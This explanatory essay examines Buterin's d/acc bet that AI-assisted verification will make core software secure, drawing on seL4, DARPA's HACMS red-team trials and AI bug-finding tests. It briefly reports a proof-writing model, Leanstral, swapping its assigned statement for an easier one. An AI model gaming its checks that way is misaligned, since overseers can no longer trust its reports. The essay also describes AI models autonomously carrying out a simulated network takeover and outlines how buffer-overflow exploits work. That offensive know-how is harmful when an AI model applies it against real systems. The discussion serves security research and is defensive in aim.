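# Defensive accelerationism's bet that AI can make software secure

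## Defensive accelerationism and its claim about secure software

Defensive accelerationism, usually shortened to d/acc, is a programme for choosing which technologies to build first. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, proposed it in November 2023. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and people use Ethereum to hold money and run programs without a company in charge. Supporters of d/acc want to speed up technologies that protect people, and prefer those that do not concentrate power in a few hands. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, quoted Buterin as first saying that the d could stand for defensive, "or perhaps decentralized, or differential", where differential means advancing some technologies ahead of others. He later added democratic.

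Defensive accelerationism covers pandemics, physical attack, false information and computer security. Buterin bets that AI, which is already very good at finding ways to break software, will eventually make the most important software very hard to break. Many security professionals would not make that bet.

### The alternatives

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto", which called for more technology, built through markets, and dismissed the fear of progress as an ideology of stagnation. Buterin (2023) replied with *My techno-optimism*, an essay of 10,000 words by Fortune (2023)'s count. He agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, and cited a century of rising life expectancy as evidence. But he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to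 the right direction, and that AI calls for unusual care. These views set d/acc apart from effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose followers want all technology, including AI, to advance as fast as it can.

Buterin was just as unhappy with the people who wanted to make AI safe by putting someone in control of it. He thought too many plans in both camps meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as Unchained quoted him. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, summarized the essay as a case for building defensive technologies rather than giving governments control of AI.

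A year later, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) gave the fullest definition, which is building technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack a system successfully with those needed to protect it. A domain is defense-dominant if reliably protecting a target takes fewer resources than breaking it. Buterin links defense to decentralization by arguing that free and decentralized societies do well where defense is easy, and that where it is hard, people either fight until the strongest rules or accept a permanent protector.

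Buterin says that leaving out any part of the definition causes problems. Spreading powerful technology widely without caring about defense leaves everyone open to the next catastrophe. Defense through central control makes the central authority a source of danger, and he cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Decentralized defense without growth gives up enormous benefits and cannot last, because whoever quietly keeps advancing will get ahead.

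The most persistent rival to defensive accelerationism is the idea of safety through one dominant actor. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version called plan C. In Buterin's summary (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), the AI companies that care about safety race to widen their lead, pause together when their systems are about to become dangerous, use the lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin objects that the plan works equally well for anyone who feels sure of being the good side. He prefers what Alexander once called asymmetric weapons, which are stronger in good hands than in bad ones, as defensive technology is meant to be. Instead of plan C, he wants wider defensive capacity and broader access to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in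 Few Hands* (2026).

### One flaw and four ways to deal with it

Suppose a program copies each message it receives over the internet into a 64-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. The programmer assumed nobody would send more than 64 bytes, so the program doesn't check the length of messages. When a 100-byte message arrives, the first 64 bytes fill the buffer and the other 36 overwrite the memory next to it.

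The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to break a security rule. It may cause no harm for years. But suppose the memory next to the buffer holds the address of the instruction where the program resumes after copying. An attacker can then write a message whose last bytes replace that address, making the program run instructions the attacker chose. This is an exploit, a working method that turns the vulnerability into a breach. Modern systems have defenses against this, so a real exploit often chains several such tricks. If attackers know of the flaw before the program's maker has released a fix, it is a zero-day.

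The fix, or patch, is a new version with a line that compares the message's length with 64 and rejects anything longer. It protects only the machines whose owners install it. The time between release and installation, called the patch gap, is risky because anyone can compare the old and new versions to see where the hole was.

The programmer might have caught the mistake earlier through ordinary testing, which means running the program on inputs that somebody chose. But messages of 10 and 64 bytes both work, so testing misses the flaw unless someone thinks to try 65. Trying every possible message is impractical, because there are 2^800 different messages of 100 bytes alone, a number with 241 digits.

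A fuzzer automatically generates a large number of inputs, feeds them to the program and watches for crashes. In this example, it would probably trigger one within moments. If the faulty copy ran only when a message opened with one particular four-byte code, purely random inputs would reach it about once in 4.3 billion tries. Good fuzzers do far better because they steer toward parts of the program they have not yet reached, but failing to find a bug still does not prove that none exists.

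A memory-safe language prevents this kind of flaw by ensuring that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. Rust enforces this by default, while C and C++ do not. In ordinary Rust code, the copy would stop with an error instead of writing a 65th byte. An attacker could no longer use the flaw to take over the machine, but might still be able to crash the service by sending long messages.

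Formal verification deals with every possible message at once. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, a computer scientist's short forecast that AI will bring the method into the mainstream, explains the procedure: the developer writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the code must do, and then proves mathematically that the code always satisfies it, even in cases nobody thought of testing. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks the proof with a small trusted program. For the buffer, a first specification might read:

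- For every message m, the program writes to no memory outside the buffer.

Nobody can prove this of the faulty program, because it is false, and the attempt breaks down exactly at messages longer than 64 bytes. After the patch, the proof goes through. Unfortunately it would also go through for a program that ignored every message. Valim (2026), in *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs*, gives the same warning about sorting: a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement "takes a list of integers, returns a list of integers". So the specification needs a second line:

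- If m has at most 64 bytes, the buffer afterwards begins with m; if m is longer, the program reports an error and leaves the buffer unchanged.

This is better but still leaves out who may send messages. It also assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully and that the processor works. The compiler and processor are part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that a security guarantee relies on but does not check. Tolmach and Klaus, writing for the verification company Runtime Verification, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification and the choice of assumptions.

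### How Buterin's claim about software grew

Cyber defense was one heading among several in Buterin's 2023 essay. His January 2025 follow-up presented it more specifically as the defense against an AI that hacks computers. He was responding to critics from the AI safety community, who had asked what use d/acc would be if superintelligent AI were only a few years away. Buterin listed ways an AI might take over the world and paired each with a defense. He also conceded that the defenses need time. To gain that time, he suggested legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a hardware mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

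Buterin made the claim much bolder in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and may wipe out humanity by 2030. He wrote that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favors defense. He argued that in the short run, an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find many bugs, but that once such tools are openly available, developers will run them on their own code and fix the bugs before release. His evidence was thin. He relied on a trend line of bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey by an AI research tool, and assumed that developers use the best security techniques. Buterin acknowledged that his view was more optimistic than the mainstream view among cybersecurity experts.

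He expected two kinds of bugs to remain. Some arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to state. Others persist in code that is not critical to security, where companies would rather spend the gains from AI on more features. He thought neither kind affects whether an attacker can seize "the thing keeping us alive". That seems too hasty for the first kind, because a hospital's rules about who may change the dose on a drug pump are also complicated, and somebody has to write them down correctly.

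The current version of the bet comes from Vitalik Buterin's May 2026 essay on formal verification. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* reproduces the post in which he announced the essay as an answer to people who think AI bug-finding will make secure code "impossible". Some of them hold that a defender must now spend more on AI than the attacker does, and some would give up open source. Buterin (2026), in a translation that the news site ChainCatcher titled *Vitalik*, calls the danger serious but transitional. He thinks AI will by default produce hasty code with more bugs, so he expects software to divide into an insecure edge and a secure core. Most software will be in the edge, where each program runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage a compromised program can do. The core will be the small body of code on which everything else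 depends and which must not fail. His candidates for it are the operating system's kernel (the part that controls the hardware and all other programs), Ethereum, some hardware, and systems that run connected devices. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, so he has an obvious stake in the argument.

Buterin's case rests only partly on proofs. He sees AI-assisted verification as speeding up older trends such as type systems, memory-safe languages, sandboxing and better testing, and points out that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reached a similar optimism without mentioning formal verification. Proofs help most where the goal is much simpler than the code. His best example is the STARK, a cryptographic certificate that a computation was carried out correctly. The software is intricate, but its security property fits on one line: if a certificate links program P, input x and output y, then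 either P(x) = y or someone has broken the underlying hash function.

*AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported in October that Buterin himself sees a risk of AI weakening the cryptography that protects digital assets and private communication. If AI weakened the hash function, the proof would still be valid but would no longer protect anyone.

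### The bet in five claims

The bet concerns the secure core. Buterin does not promise that all software will be secure, and he expects bugs to multiply elsewhere, so a bad year for ordinary apps would not refute him. A run of break-ins through verified kernels would. Laid out as an argument, the bet needs all of the following:

1. Developers can make critical code nearly free of exploitable flaws.
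2. AI makes this affordable.
3. Defenders get such tools in time.
4. The owners of critical systems deploy the results widely.
5. Sandboxes and similar barriers contain whatever stays insecure.

Whether nearly flawless code is possible depends on what the best teams can do with unlimited resources. The way to test this is to take the software with the strongest proofs and count the flaws people have still found in it. Buterin acknowledges that there are some, and he collects cases in which developers had verified only part of a program or had forgotten to specify a property that turned out to be crucial.

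Machine-checkable proofs have existed for nearly 60 years but stayed a niche because writing them is tedious. Buterin now lets AI models write them unsupervised for hours, since the proof assistant rejects any invalid proof. One of the models, Leanstral, runs on his laptop at about 15 tokens (word fragments) a second. It once replaced the statement it had to prove with an easier one, so a person still has to read the final statement. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* also predicts that automated proving will let verification scale. Galois does formal-methods work and stands to gain if the prediction is right.

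The bet could fail because of timing even if the tools are cheap and good. Buterin's endgame depends on developers having bug finders roughly as good as the attackers', but attackers can start at once on existing code, while defenders have to repair or replace it. The need for rough parity is also why he fears a single lab getting far ahead, since nobody else would have the means to keep up.

His case is weakest on deployment. In *My response to AI 2027* he agreed that many of his countermeasures, which range well beyond software, look unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline, but replied that the scenario already assumes AI able to remake the economy within a few years. That is a fair reply to the scenario, but it doesn't help a water utility that runs ten-year-old controllers and has nobody to update them.

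Containment relies on the claim about flawless code, because a sandbox is itself software and a hole in it lets the attacker out. Even a perfect sandbox only stops the damage from spreading, so an attacker who hijacks a mail program inside it can still read the mail.

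## The theoretical case that AI ends up favouring defenders

Buterin expects developers to run openly available bug finders on their own code. His argument depends on developers searching first, which they can do because they have the code before anyone else. They can include the search in the automatic checks that every change must pass before release. Attackers can run the same tool on the finished program, but by then developers will have fixed the flaws it is good at finding. Buterin called this the natural equilibrium in *My response to AI 2027*. It looks stable because developers who skip the search ship flaws that anyone with the tool can find, and attackers gain little by repeating a search the developer has already done.

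Developers released the software already in use without any such search, so the dangerous transition lasts until somebody has searched the old code and repaired or replaced it. Buterin expects defenders to be better off after the transition than they were before AI, but he doesn't say when it will end.

Buterin also has a political reason to want this outcome. The cypherpunks, activists who promote encryption as a protection against powerful institutions, assumed that building a digital castle is much easier than destroying one. If they were wrong, he argues, internet security can come only from economies of scale and hunting down potential attackers around the world. That would give power to the large central actors that d/acc is meant to do without.

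Flaws that arise because human intentions are hard to state would remain after the transition. Users consider a program secure, roughly, if it does nothing against their expectations or interests, and nobody can write those down in full. Buterin proposes redundancy, in which the developer states the same intention in several forms and has the computer check that they agree. A programmer who writes a Fibonacci function already does this by giving the formula, declaring that inputs and outputs are whole numbers, and listing the first ten values as a test. Formal verification allows many more such statements, including a slow, readable version of the program that the fast version must match.

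Redundancy catches slips, where the developer meant one thing and wrote another, but is much weaker against a wrong idea that the developer repeats in every form. Buterin concedes that ten implementations of Ethereum's virtual machine, which runs programs stored on the blockchain, could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw. He thinks this is much less likely than a fatal flaw in one of today's implementations.

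### How good the bug finder has to be

Take a program with n exploitable flaws. The developer finds and removes each one with probability d before release. An attacker then finds each survivor with probability a, and needs only one to break in. A given flaw lets the attacker in if it survives and the attacker finds it, which happens with probability a(1 − d). If the flaws are independent of one another, the chance that none of them lets the attacker in is (1 − a(1 − d))^n. The chance of a breach is therefore

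P = 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^n

Here is what the formula gives for an attacker who finds half of the survivors (a = 0.5):

| Share of flaws the developer removes (d) | Breach chance, n = 100 | Breach chance, n = 30 | Breach chance, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 79% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 39% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

If a developer removes 90 of 100 flaws, ten remain on average. The attacker finds about five of those and needs only one, so the developer's work has barely reduced the risk of a break-in. Most of the benefit comes from removing the last few flaws. Even if Buterin is right, then, the early years of AI bug-finding could produce enormous numbers of fixes and hardly any fall in break-ins. Neither a large number of fixed bugs nor a bad year for break-ins is strong evidence for or against his bet.

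The crypto news outlet Bankless sums up Buterin's claim for AI-assisted verification as a meaningful reduction in catastrophic risk. A fall from 99 percent to 5 percent would certainly fit that description, but it would not be good enough for an operating system kernel on which everything else depends. Buterin has a stronger hope for the secure core, that bugs there will stop being inevitable.

The formula favors defenders in one way, because it caps the attacker's skill, a, at 1. If the developer has a 99.9 percent chance of removing each of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds every remaining flaw still gets in only 9.5 percent of the time, however much they spend, because usually no flaws remain.

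Now suppose both sides use the same tool, which finds any given flaw with probability q. If their searches are independent, then a and d both equal q, and the attacker has n × q × (1 − q) usable flaws on average. For 100 flaws, that is 9 when q is 0.1, 25 when q is 0.5, and 9 again when q is 0.9. Better tools therefore help the attacker until q reaches 0.5, and help the defender after that. The chance of a breach is still 63 percent when q is 0.99, and 9.5 percent when q is 0.999.

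But two runs of the same tool are unlikely to be independent. The developer has already removed the flaws the tool finds easily, so an attacker using it will tend to miss the ones that remain. Suppose the developer removes only 90 percent of the flaws, but the attacker's chance of finding each remaining one drops from 0.5 to 0.01. The chance of a breach then falls from 99 percent to 9.5 percent. It would be zero if the tool gave identical results every time. Buterin's equilibrium depends much more on this overlap than on the developer removing nearly every flaw.

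The developer can also reduce n. Moving to a memory-safe language, or proving that a program never writes outside its buffers, removes a whole class of flaw before any search begins. If that takes n from 100 to 10, removing 99 percent of the remaining flaws makes the software as safe as removing 99.9 percent of the original 100. Writing more code raises n, and with 1,000 flaws, even d = 0.999 leaves a 39 percent chance of a breach.

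That is the best argument for splitting software into a secure core and an insecure edge. Buterin wants developers to keep the core small, shrink it where they can, and use the gains from AI to secure it. At the edge, he would tolerate more bugs if they are minor, since buggy software can be better than none. Each edge program would get only the permissions it needs. Suppose an attacker breaks into an edge program 99 percent of the time, and the core beneath it, including the sandbox, holds ten flaws, of which developers remove 99.9 percent on average. The attacker then takes over the whole machine about one time in 200.

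### Whether the flaws run out

Security researchers have argued for some 20 years about how many vulnerabilities a program contains. The security writers Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier framed the question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If a program has few, each fix removes a noticeable share of what attackers could find. If it has a vast number, a fix changes almost nothing, because an attacker would probably have found a different one.

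In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) describe a pessimistic argument that Eric Rescorla made in 2005. He claimed that when a defender finds a flaw, attackers are unlikely to find the same one independently. If so, defenders' searching would barely reduce the supply of flaws available to attackers, and attackers would gain if both sides searched harder. The most sophisticated study of rediscovery that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of, by the RAND Corporation in 2017, supported his claim about rediscovery but did not settle it.

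Garfinkel and Dafoe, two Oxford researchers, then showed that Rescorla could be right about small efforts and wrong about large ones. They let N be the number of flaws in the defender's systems. A and D are the efforts of attacker and defender, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. As long as neither effort exceeds N, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

E[S] = A × (N − D) / N

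If a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker is left with an average of A × (N − D)/N usable flaws that the defender has missed. This equals n × a × (1 − d) in the breach model, with n = N, a = A/N and d = D/N. If each side finds 100 flaws in a program with 10,000, the attacker keeps an average of 99 zero-days, which is the situation Rescorla describes. If the program has only 120 flaws, the attacker keeps about 17.

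When both sides spend equally, the number of zero-days rises with spending until each side has found half of the flaws, and then falls. With ten flaws, it peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five and drops to 0.9 when each finds nine. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, and explain it with the example of a border wall. A wall along half of a border does little because the invader goes round it, so finishing the wall far more than doubles its value. They also calculate that, to expect one zero-day, an attacker needs two units of effort against a defender who finds five of the ten flaws, and ten units against one who finds nine. If the defender finds more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

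Their result assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that each side's discoveries grow in step with its effort until no flaws are left, and that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The pattern still holds when they relax the first two assumptions. Correlated discoveries help the defender, and the researchers suggest that highly optimized tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than people do. Weighing this against attackers' early advantage, they judged in 2019 that the short-term effect of automation was ambiguous.

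The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is harder to accept for AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defense would be decisively favored if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear. Buterin himself expects AI to produce large amounts of hasty code, so this condition may never hold outside a small, slowly changing core of software. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, which ignores faulty fixes and the patch gap.

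The classic evidence that flaws do run out comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers make security their priority. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) followed its code through 15 versions over 7.5 years. They found that 61 percent of the lines in the last version had not changed since the study began. About 62 percent of the reported vulnerabilities also dated from before the study, and reports of these old flaws became less frequent over time. In the code added or changed in each version, they counted at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or about one per 30,000 lines, but warned that this figure would grow as people reported more.

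*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors did. These findings are consistent with old code becoming more secure because people keep fixing it, and they give no reason to expect the same of a large volume of new code.

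A falling rate of reports can also mean that the searchers have found all the flaws they can see. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, discusses a bug in OpenBSD's networking code that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was strong enough to understand. Seeing it requires combining three facts: the program fails to check the start of a range, a number can overflow, and the program can then enter a branch that handles a missing record as though it were there. Each looks harmless or unimportant alone. So the number of flaws that matters is the number the best available searcher can find, and it can jump when a better searcher arrives. Rescorla's pessimism and the OpenBSD figures could both be right, each for a different generation of tools.

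### Whether the bigger budget wins

Some people draw a much bleaker conclusion from AI bug-finding than Buterin does. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) argues that, to harden a system, defenders must spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them. The title refers to the mechanism by which some cryptocurrencies reward whoever does the most computation, so that a bigger budget wins and cleverness doesn't help.

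The evidence comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2026. The institute tested several models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take people 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it. Each Mythos attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, worth about $12,500. The models kept getting further with more tokens, and the institute saw no sign of diminishing returns at any budget it tried.

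This is good evidence that spending more gets an attacker further through a long attack, but poor evidence that it always finds another flaw. The simulated network was built to be broken into, and nobody was repairing it between attempts. Security becomes a spending contest only if the supply of flaws is never exhausted, so that after a developer has spent a million dollars, the next million still finds as many. If the supply is finite and the developer finds and fixes nearly all of the flaws, the ceiling in the breach model applies, and a richer attacker is paying to search code with almost none left.

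Even if its premise is right, the spending view is less bleak than it sounds. A rational attacker won't spend more on an exploit than it is worth, so *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* treats that value as setting the price of security. A small business's booking system may need very little spending, but Ethereum needs far more because a working exploit could be worth a fortune. Defenders can also pool their budgets, since all the companies that use an open-source library can pay to search it for vulnerabilities. They would lose this advantage if they followed a suggestion from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, to have AI rewrite simple functions rather than import them from shared libraries. He made it after several attacks that spread through such libraries. A company that writes its own version must pay for the search alone, though attackers will spend more on the shared library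 because it is a more valuable target.

Sanfilippo objects to the proof-of-work analogy itself. Enough computation is guaranteed to solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but a language model that searches the same code repeatedly eventually runs out of meaningfully different paths to try, and is then limited by its intelligence. A weak model will never understand the OpenBSD bug, however many tokens it gets. Sanfilippo tested a smaller open model and found that it flagged the missing check and the overflow without understanding why the combination was dangerous. Models of middling strength were less likely to report anything there, because they hallucinate less but still cannot identify the real problem. Sanfilippo concludes that better models, and faster access to them, will decide who wins.

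If Sanfilippo is right, Buterin's equilibrium works well when attackers and defenders have equally capable models. Suppose the developers' model can find 90 of a program's 100 flaws, and they run it and fix what it finds until it turns up nothing more. An attacker with the same model will find no flaws left to exploit, but the first attacker to get a model that can find 95 will find five. Each new generation of models would then bring a new period of danger, and the transition would end only when better models stopped finding more flaws in the core.

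Defenders can cover each of these periods if they get the new model first. Anthropic gave Mythos only to makers of critical software at first. That example is uncomfortable for Buterin, who wants bug finders to be openly available, because defenders have a head start only while somebody withholds the tool. For d/acc, a company with that much control over everyone else's security is part of the problem.

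### Whether searching can ever be enough

Galois argues that defenders will lose if security depends on who has the strongest bug finder, because attackers need only one good flaw while defenders have to find them all. It therefore wants developers to prove that critical components behave as intended, rather than rely on finding bugs faster. In its view, a proof that rules out a class of flaw ends the need for further patches against that class.

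The exponent n in the breach model represents a real asymmetry, which makes the defender's task demanding but not impossible. Concluding that defenders lose also requires assuming that searching always leaves something for the attacker to find. Developers at Mozilla believe instead that defects are finite and that AI can find them all. If they are right about their own browser, patching could be enough to secure it, provided they also stay ahead of the flaws in new code.

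Buterin replies to both views by favouring both search and proof, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose proofs eliminate 90 of a program's 100 flaws. If the developers have a 90 percent chance of catching each of the remaining ten, and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each one they miss, the attacker still gets in about 40 percent of the time. The developers need a 99 percent chance of catching each flaw to reduce that to about 5 percent. Proof makes the search easier but doesn't replace it unless the proof covers everything an attacker could use.

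Buterin thinks proof has a clear advantage where parts of a system interact. Two components can each be sound and still fail together, and people find it too hard to reason about the whole system. A computer can check a proof that covers all of it. If such a proof can be written for a whole kernel or encryption library, nobody has to notice an unlikely combination of harmless-looking details, as someone had to do to find the OpenBSD bug.

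None of this helps if the specification leaves out a crucial property. A bug finder can sometimes catch such an omission by checking what the finished program does for behavior that nobody would want, so even a developer with a complete proof has a reason to keep searching for bugs.

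## The record of software proved correct by human experts

Long before AI could write proofs, a few teams of experts proved whole programs correct, and the larger programs took years. Their results are the best evidence on the first claim in Buterin's bet, that developers can make critical code nearly free of exploitable flaws. Developers can do this for small programs, but most of the software people depend on is larger and keeps changing.

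### What the seL4 team proved

An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing protects the rest of the machine from its mistakes. A microkernel keeps only the essentials there, such as switching between programs, controlling access to memory and passing messages. Device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel that a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, and the University of New South Wales designed from the start to be verified. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team completed the main proof on 29 July 2009.

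The team proved functional correctness, which means that the C code never does anything its specification does not allow. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe three layers, all of which they expressed in the proof assistant Isabelle. The scheduler, which decides what program runs next, shows how they differ:

1. The abstract specification (4,900 lines) states what the kernel does. Its scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle.
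2. The executable specification (13,000 lines) states how. Its scheduler searches a set of queues in order of priority. The team wrote this layer first in Haskell, a language close to mathematics, so that they could run it before translating it automatically.
3. The C code does the same job with pointers and tightly packed data, for speed.

The proof shows that each layer refines the one above it, meaning that the upper layer allows everything the lower one can do. For each pair of neighbouring layers, the team defined which of their states match. They then showed that whenever the lower layer takes a step from a matching state, the upper layer can take one that leaves the two matching again. Two such refinements connect the C code to the abstract specification. In the model, ordinary programs can do anything with the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well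 as buggy ones.

Much of the work went into invariants, which are statements that must always be true, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Invariants took 80 percent of the effort on the upper link.

The team proved that every array access stays within bounds, which rules out the unchecked 100-byte message from the earlier example. The proof also rules out invalid pointers, crashes and kernel calls that never finish. Tests, early use and student projects had uncovered 16 bugs in the C code before the team began verifying it, and verification uncovered another 144. Most were slips such as typos or misread specifications, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

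### What the proof takes for granted

Software can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows something dangerous. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report two further proofs that address this problem. One shows that the kernel stops programs from altering data without authority (integrity), and the other that it stops them from learning data without authority (confidentiality).

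Proving integrity took only 7.4 person-months, because any property of this type that holds for the abstract specification automatically holds for the code. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months. If a specification allows two outcomes, code that uses a secret to choose between them obeys the specification but still leaks the secret. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the specification and update the existing proofs before they could finish the confidentiality proof.

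In 2009 the seL4 team assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. They later removed the need to trust the compiler by using automatic tools to show that the compiled binary matches the C code's behaviour. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports this result for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. The other assumptions remained. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the proofs apply to a single processor core and cannot rule out leaks through timing. The confidentiality proof has covered the widely used 64-bit Arm processors only since 2026.

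Attackers will look for flaws in whatever the proofs don't cover. Release 17.0.0 of seL4, also from 2026, followed an audit of code outside the proofs and fixed security problems in unverified versions of the kernel. Anthropic had reported some of the problems.

### Letting attackers loose on verified vehicles

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had professional attackers test verified software. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) worked on vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), an account written partly inside DARPA, the attackers, or red team, had to work remotely but had the source code and every design document.

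The red team spent its first six weeks attacking the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines, by the count in DARPA's *HACMS*. For much of this they used Ivory, a restricted language from Galois that produces memory-safe C. They proved three things:

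- The software is memory-safe.
- It drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

This is much weaker than functional correctness, which would have been far harder to prove for 80,000 lines of code. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

For a harsher test, the researchers added a second computer to the quadcopter, running seL4, which divided the machine into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including all communication with the ground. The other held unverified software: Linux and a camera application. They set up the helicopter in a similar way and gave the red team administrator access inside the Linux partition. After six weeks the attackers had neither escaped from the partition nor disturbed the flight of either aircraft. In one trial they attacked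 from inside the quadcopter while it was in the air and broke the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. DARPA later repeated the attack on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard, and the red team failed again.

DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system to this day. *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report of the red team at Draper Laboratory, says the researchers achieved an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but adds that "vulnerabilities in these systems remained at the end of the program". Both statements can be true, since Draper assessed every vehicle in the programme and counted weaknesses as well as successful break-ins. Somebody had also found, by hand, a replay attack on software from the Ivory toolset, in which the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again. A proof that the vehicle drops messages without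 valid credentials does not rule this out, because the copied message has valid credentials.

HACMS is the best evidence so far for Buterin's claim about containment. The attackers started with full privileges in one partition and had the system's plans, but they did not get out of it. The test covered only a few vehicles and gave human experts six weeks at a time. A modern AI bug finder might do better, although against seL4 it would have to find a case where the proof's assumptions don't hold.

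Adoption has been slow. Heiser reports that seL4 runs in national security systems and, since 2024, in electric cars from the Chinese maker NIO. But seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and most successful deployments have depended on its creators or on companies that hired several graduates of their university. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* still calls for broad adoption.

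### What a proof cost before AI

Writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into work specific to seL4. The team expected that verifying a second kernel of the same kind would take six person-years.

The proof ran to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. Kleppmann puts the labor at half a person-day per line of code. In a working year of 1,760 hours, that comes to:

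- 4 hours per line for the full 20 person-years
- 2.2 hours per line without the tools
- 1.2 hours per line at the team's estimate for a repeat

The number of lines of proof per line of code varies a lot between projects. Fisher and colleagues list nine for a verified hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one machine) and 100 for a browser sandbox checker.

seL4 was cheap by the standards of high-assurance software. Klein and colleagues calculate that writing and verifying it cost $362 per line, while Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* quotes a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a traditional security certification that gives less assurance. Even so, few developers would pay $362 per line. Kleppmann argues that this is because bugs in most software are expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and users bear much of the cost of the bugs anyway.

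Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. For 30 million, about 3,450 times the size of seL4, the seL4 figures imply the following effort:

| How effort grows with size | Person-years |
|---|---|
| In proportion, from the full 20 person-years | 69,000 |
| In proportion, from the 6 person-years for a repeat | 21,000 |
| With the square of size, from the 11 person-years on seL4 itself | 131 million |

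The last row assumes that effort grows with the square of the specification's length, as Heiser reports, and that the specification grows in proportion to the code. Dividing a system into k equal modules, each with its own proof, would in theory divide the total effort by k. Splitting the 30 million lines into 3,450 modules the size of seL4 would reduce the estimate from 131 million person-years to about 38,000. Heiser calls this kind of calculation highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would almost certainly be longer in total than the original. A minimal kernel is also hard to divide because its functions depend heavily on one another.

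At $362 per line, verifying the 30 million lines would cost about $11 billion. A large technology company could afford that, but it could not hire enough experts to do the work. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. The 69,000 person-years of work would have taken 5,000 experts about 14 years, even if they had worked on nothing else. That is why the HACMS researchers left Linux unverified and put a verified kernel underneath it.

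### Why a small change could cost a year

A proof is about one exact program. When somebody changes the program, every part of the proof that relied on the old behavior needs another look. The seL4 team re-checks all its proofs automatically after each change to the code, which shows at once where they fail, but for years people had to do the repairs. Klein and colleagues recorded what some changes cost:

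| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About a day to write | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing ones | A day to design and write | About a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell prototype modified, 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

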